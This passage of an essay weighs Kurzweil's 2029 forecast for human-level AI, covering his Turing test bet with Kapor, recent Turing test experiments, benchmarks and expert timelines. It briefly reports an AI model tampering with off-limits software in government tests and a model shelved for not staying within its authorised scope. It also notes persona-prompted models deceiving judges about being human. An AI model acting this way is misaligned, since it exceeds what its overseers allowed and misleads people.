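A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century gives a rough idea of how much less certain. It estimates the chance of something that has never happened by using only the length of the wait so far. After T years without success, the probability of success within the next m years is

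m / (T + m + 1)

Legg made his forecast 53 years after the Dartmouth conference, with 27 years left until the end of 2036. The rule therefore gives a probability of 27/81, or one in three, while Legg's figure was over 90 per cent. The rule is crude because it treats every year alike and ignores the enormous growth in money and computing devoted to AI, and correcting for either would bring the estimate closer to Legg's. The failures of the previous half-century were a good reason to doubt his confidence, but even someone who relied on them alone had no grounds for ruling out his dates.

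## Is human-level AI by 2029 on course?

Kurzweil's date is three years away, and he has not changed it. But he has described what should exist by then in several ways, and AI is much closer to meeting some of these descriptions than others.

### What did Kurzweil say would exist?

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would routinely pass the Turing test by 2029. In June 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that Kurzweil seemed to have postponed human-level AI to about 2032. Kurzweil emailed him to deny it, as Marcus (2024) reported in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil still defined AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can, and he still expected it by 2029. He explained that he had only meant that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher standard and might take longer.

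He gave a stricter definition in a podcast interview, saying that AGI should match "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. No educated person can do that, so a system could meet the definition in his email and still be far from meeting this one. He repeated his 2029 date on Peter Diamandis's podcast, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He thought Elon Musk's 2026 date was too early, because people would not be convinced until perhaps 2027 or 2028.

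The Turing test is yet another standard. A machine might pass it by chatting convincingly for two hours, even if it couldn't plan a laboratory experiment. One that matched the experts in every field would have to withhold most of its knowledge to seem human.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Only the Turing test forecast has agreed rules for settling it. In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor made it the subject of the Long Now Foundation's first wager. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

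The rules are in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Each man chooses one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three "foils", people whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges and foils may not use machine intelligence to help them. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

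- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

A computer that the judges accepted as human but ranked below everyone else would therefore fail. Even a perfect imitation could fail the second condition by chance. If the judges saw no difference between the candidates and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the condition in somewhat more than half of trials.

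Each session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't say how many of them the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. Suppose each judge identifies the computer correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The computer then fools at least two of the three judges in about 10 per cent of trials. Leaving the rankings aside, it has a 28 per cent chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only a 3 per cent chance of passing at least two.

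Any committee member can call a session before the final one in 2029 by paying for it. As of late 2026, it seems that no session has taken place and neither man has conceded.

Kurzweil has already rejected one claim that would have fulfilled his prediction early. In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges. *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* reports that Kurzweil objected because the boy's age and second-language English excused the chatbot's mistakes. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he published a transcript of a conversation with the chatbot to show its weaknesses. He had written in his 2005 book that people would make such claims too early and that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself",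 would debunk them.

### Five minutes or two hours

Better evidence came in March 2025, when Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the results of a larger experiment. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version and includes a longer follow-up.

Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages. Some models received only background information and a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a "persona", an instruction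 to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The follow-up had 205 new participants and 396 games of fifteen minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
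| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

Judges who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention, and the judges usually identified it as a machine. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, which is an odd result for a test of whether people can tell the difference, because a judge who knew this could reverse every guess and be right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also seem more human than others if two people competed.

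*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in a Finnish-language experiment with about 66 people in May 2026. The judges made a choice after each question and pair of answers, so they had even less information to base it on.

These experiments make a pass under Kapor's terms more likely but fall far short of those terms. The bet's judges have two hours with each candidate, while Jones and Bergen's judges had fifteen minutes for two. More time may help judges. Among the Prolific participants, Llama with its persona won 65 per cent of the short games but 56 per cent of the long ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the number of messages in a long game had no effect on accuracy.

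The judges would also be different. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions. A committee that includes Kapor or someone who shares his views would presumably look for judges who know such tricks. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as judges and rewards for accuracy. But they found that people who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them.

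Their results do weaken one of Kapor's main reasons. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002), he argued that a machine would have to converse at least as competently as a person, and he doubted that it could learn from books what people learn by having bodies, feelings and lives. But asking about human experience was among the least effective strategies for telling machines from people in the experiment, probably because models learn from a huge amount of writing about experiences like falling in love. Kapor could still be right about a two-hour test, in which a judge could ask for hundreds of details of one life and check whether they are consistent.

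A machine also has to try to seem like an ordinary person, or at least follow instructions to do so. In Jones and Bergen's games, not knowing something was one of the best clues that a player was human. In *AGI When?*, a discussion on a prediction market, one commenter argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the bet requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules even if AI becomes intelligent enough. The persona prompts show that short deceptions need no special training. Keeping up an invented life for 24 hours of interviews is harder, and a company would gain little but publicity from preparing a model for it.

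Forecasters mostly expected Kurzweil to win his bet when they last gave comparable odds. In September 2025, the forecast from 524 people on the forecasting website Metaculus was 85 per cent for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). That July, the forecast on the prediction market Manifold was 60 per cent for *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* Metaculus users also gave a median date of April 2029 for an AI to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. That date implies little better than even odds before 2030, so the 85 per cent forecast makes sense only if people thought the bet's version of the test was considerably easier.

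### What can the systems of 2026 do?

Kurzweil's email refers to any cognitive task, which no single test measures. METR estimated in the spring that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. Research is less tidy than METR's tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

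Unfamiliar puzzles used to be a clear weakness of AI models. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them, while the best model at launch scored 0.5 per cent. In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

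The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The lower score, 62.7 per cent, is from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, so it is the fair figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher score is from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information a model retains over a long game. It seems more relevant to Kurzweil's forecast, which is about what machines can do at all, since people are allowed to take notes too. The gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of the game. ARC Prize added that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

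Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Astra has since solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set and then the last one that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Hardly any educated people can do work like this, so in mathematics the standard in Kurzweil's email already looks too low.

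Reliability is much worse. On OpenAI's own tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful attempts, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found a more serious problem in simulated tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29 per cent of runs, the model tampered with software that outsiders would install, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were off limits, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6 per cent of runs.

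Whether this counts against Kurzweil depends on what "can" means. If it means succeeding some of the time, a system that completes a task half the time can do it. An educated person can do their job in a stronger sense, which includes doing it reliably and knowing when to stop and ask.

### Near, here or decades away?

Some researchers think human-level AI has already arrived. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue this and cite GPT-4.5's 73 per cent result in a Turing test as evidence that machines show general competence like a person's. A test in which most judges made small talk seems too weak to support that conclusion. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that people disagree about whether language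 models have passed the test and whether passing would show intelligence.

Leaders of the AI companies mostly say that the threshold is close. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI will build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Both expect current trends to continue and AI to do a growing share of the research. Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise AGI research as a field, also gives 2029 as the date for human-level AI in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

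Marcus disputed in September that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). In 2022 he had offered Musk a bet on whether AGI would exist by 2029, based on five tests. An AI would have to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that AI is close to passing the proof test. It looks far from passing the cooking test, but Kurzweil's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks. Marcus and Kurzweil could therefore agree on all the facts in 2029 and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

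Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world works, which text describes poorly. If he is right, scores on text-based tests could keep rising while the remaining weaknesses persist. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a technology takes decades to spread widely enough to reshape the economy, which could be true even if Kurzweil's system appears on time.

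The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) in 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80 per cent likely, so the experts gave it roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050.

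### Definitions or expectations?

These forecasts refer to quite different things:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, December 2025 | AI that does the intellectual tasks people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system that passes a text-based Turing test and two exams and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil, June 2024 | AI that can do any cognitive task an educated person can | By 2029 |
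| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test and exams in knowledge and coding, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts' survey, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

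Differences in definition probably explain most of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates, since each question had close to 2,000 forecasters from the same website. But they can't explain all disagreement about the date, because the researchers in the Cybernews poll disagreed widely while using the same definition.

How much a stricter definition delays the predicted date also depends on how fast someone expects AI to improve. Suppose the stricter definition requires a system to handle tasks a thousand times as long, which is about ten doublings of METR's time horizon. That adds a little over three years for someone who expects a doubling every four months, and twenty years for someone who expects progress to slow to a doubling every two years. The gap between 2029 and 2050 therefore seems to come mostly from different expectations about the pace of progress, because a stricter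 definition adds two decades only for people who expect a slowdown.

The institute's experts answered in April and May, before Astra came out. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But scoring well on tests is easier than outperforming professionals in every occupation, so those results don't show how far off the 2050 estimate is, if at all.

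Others want to replace the definitions. The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026) includes a "Turing-AGI Test" from AI researcher Andrew Ng, in which a judge gives a machine several days of computer-based work and compares it with a skilled professional. This would test most of what Kurzweil's email describes and would be hard to pass by using slang. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a *Science* article that rejects the comparison with people altogether, on the grounds that imitating or replacing humans is the wrong goal for AI.

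### Will the date be met?

METR's time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours dates from March 2026, 45 months before the end of 2029. If the horizon doubled every seven months, its average pace since 2019, it would reach about 1,400 hours by then, or eight months of full-time work. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about nineteen years of work, far too long for anyone to measure. Even the shorter horizon would cover most of the separate tasks educated people do at a desk.

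AI will therefore likely be able to do most of this work by 2029, at least with some supervision. But Kurzweil said "any" cognitive task, and one lasting weakness would make that false. The most likely weaknesses are in reliability over weeks, judgement about goals that nobody has spelled out, and learning on the job as people do. AI seems less likely to match every expert at once by 2029. Kurzweil can officially win the bet only if someone enters a machine that pretends to be an ordinary person.

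Companies may also choose to slow down. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released, so people could still be arguing in 2030 about whether human-level AI existed in 2029.

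### Was 2029 a better forecast than its rivals?

We can already compare Kurzweil's forecast with those of his contemporaries, because some of theirs would be wrong if human-level AI arrived at any time in the next few years. According to TWiT, he recalls that experts at a Stanford conference around 2000 expected it to take a hundred years. In 2008, Aaronson guessed that it would take many centuries. Compared with these forecasts, 2029 already looks good. Hans Moravec's forecast was too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous list, includes his 1988 prediction of humanlike computers by about 2010.

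It is not yet clear whether Kurzweil's date will prove more accurate than more moderate predictions. The researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a median date of 2040, so Kurzweil's will be closer if human-level AI arrives before the middle of 2034. In that case he would deserve extra credit, because he chose his date more than a decade before they answered. Legg's average date of 2028 is so near Kurzweil's that the two will probably prove about equally accurate, but Legg's forecast is more useful because he also said how uncertain he was.

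Some of Kurzweil's success could be luck. When dozens of people name dates spread over a century, one of them will be close, and that person will seem to have had a method. Kurzweil was already famous for this prediction in 1999, so nobody singled him out in hindsight. But we can't infer much from one success about how accurate his next prediction would be.

### Would a hit vindicate the reasoning?

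Kurzweil still presents the date as a result of the trend in computing. In 2024 he told Science Friday that matching a person would take about a trillion calculations per second, that he had expected this in 2029, and that "we're right on that track". His earlier estimate for the brain was 10^16 calculations per second, ten thousand times as much. If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10^15, a tenth of his earlier estimate. At the pace in his own data, a dollar would buy a trillion calculations per second around 2027, but $1,000 would not buy 10^16 until about 2031.

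His original argument allowed about another decade for the software after the hardware arrived. With the price of computing corrected, the hardware arrives in 2031, and the same argument puts human-level AI in the early 2040s. If it appears in 2029, it will be more than ten years ahead of that schedule.

He would have been right about the date despite overestimating both how quickly computing would become cheaper and how much had to be done first. Companies spent far more on computing, and the software did not need to wait for brain science.

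Kurzweil's broader idea was that enough computing power, together with programs that learn, would produce intelligence within a few decades. That idea has done very well, and few people in 1999 would have put a date on it, so a defender could call this assessment too strict. But the idea would have fitted 2015 or 2050 about as well as 2029. To get a particular year, Kurzweil needed the price curve and the estimate of the brain's computing power, and both have turned out wrong.
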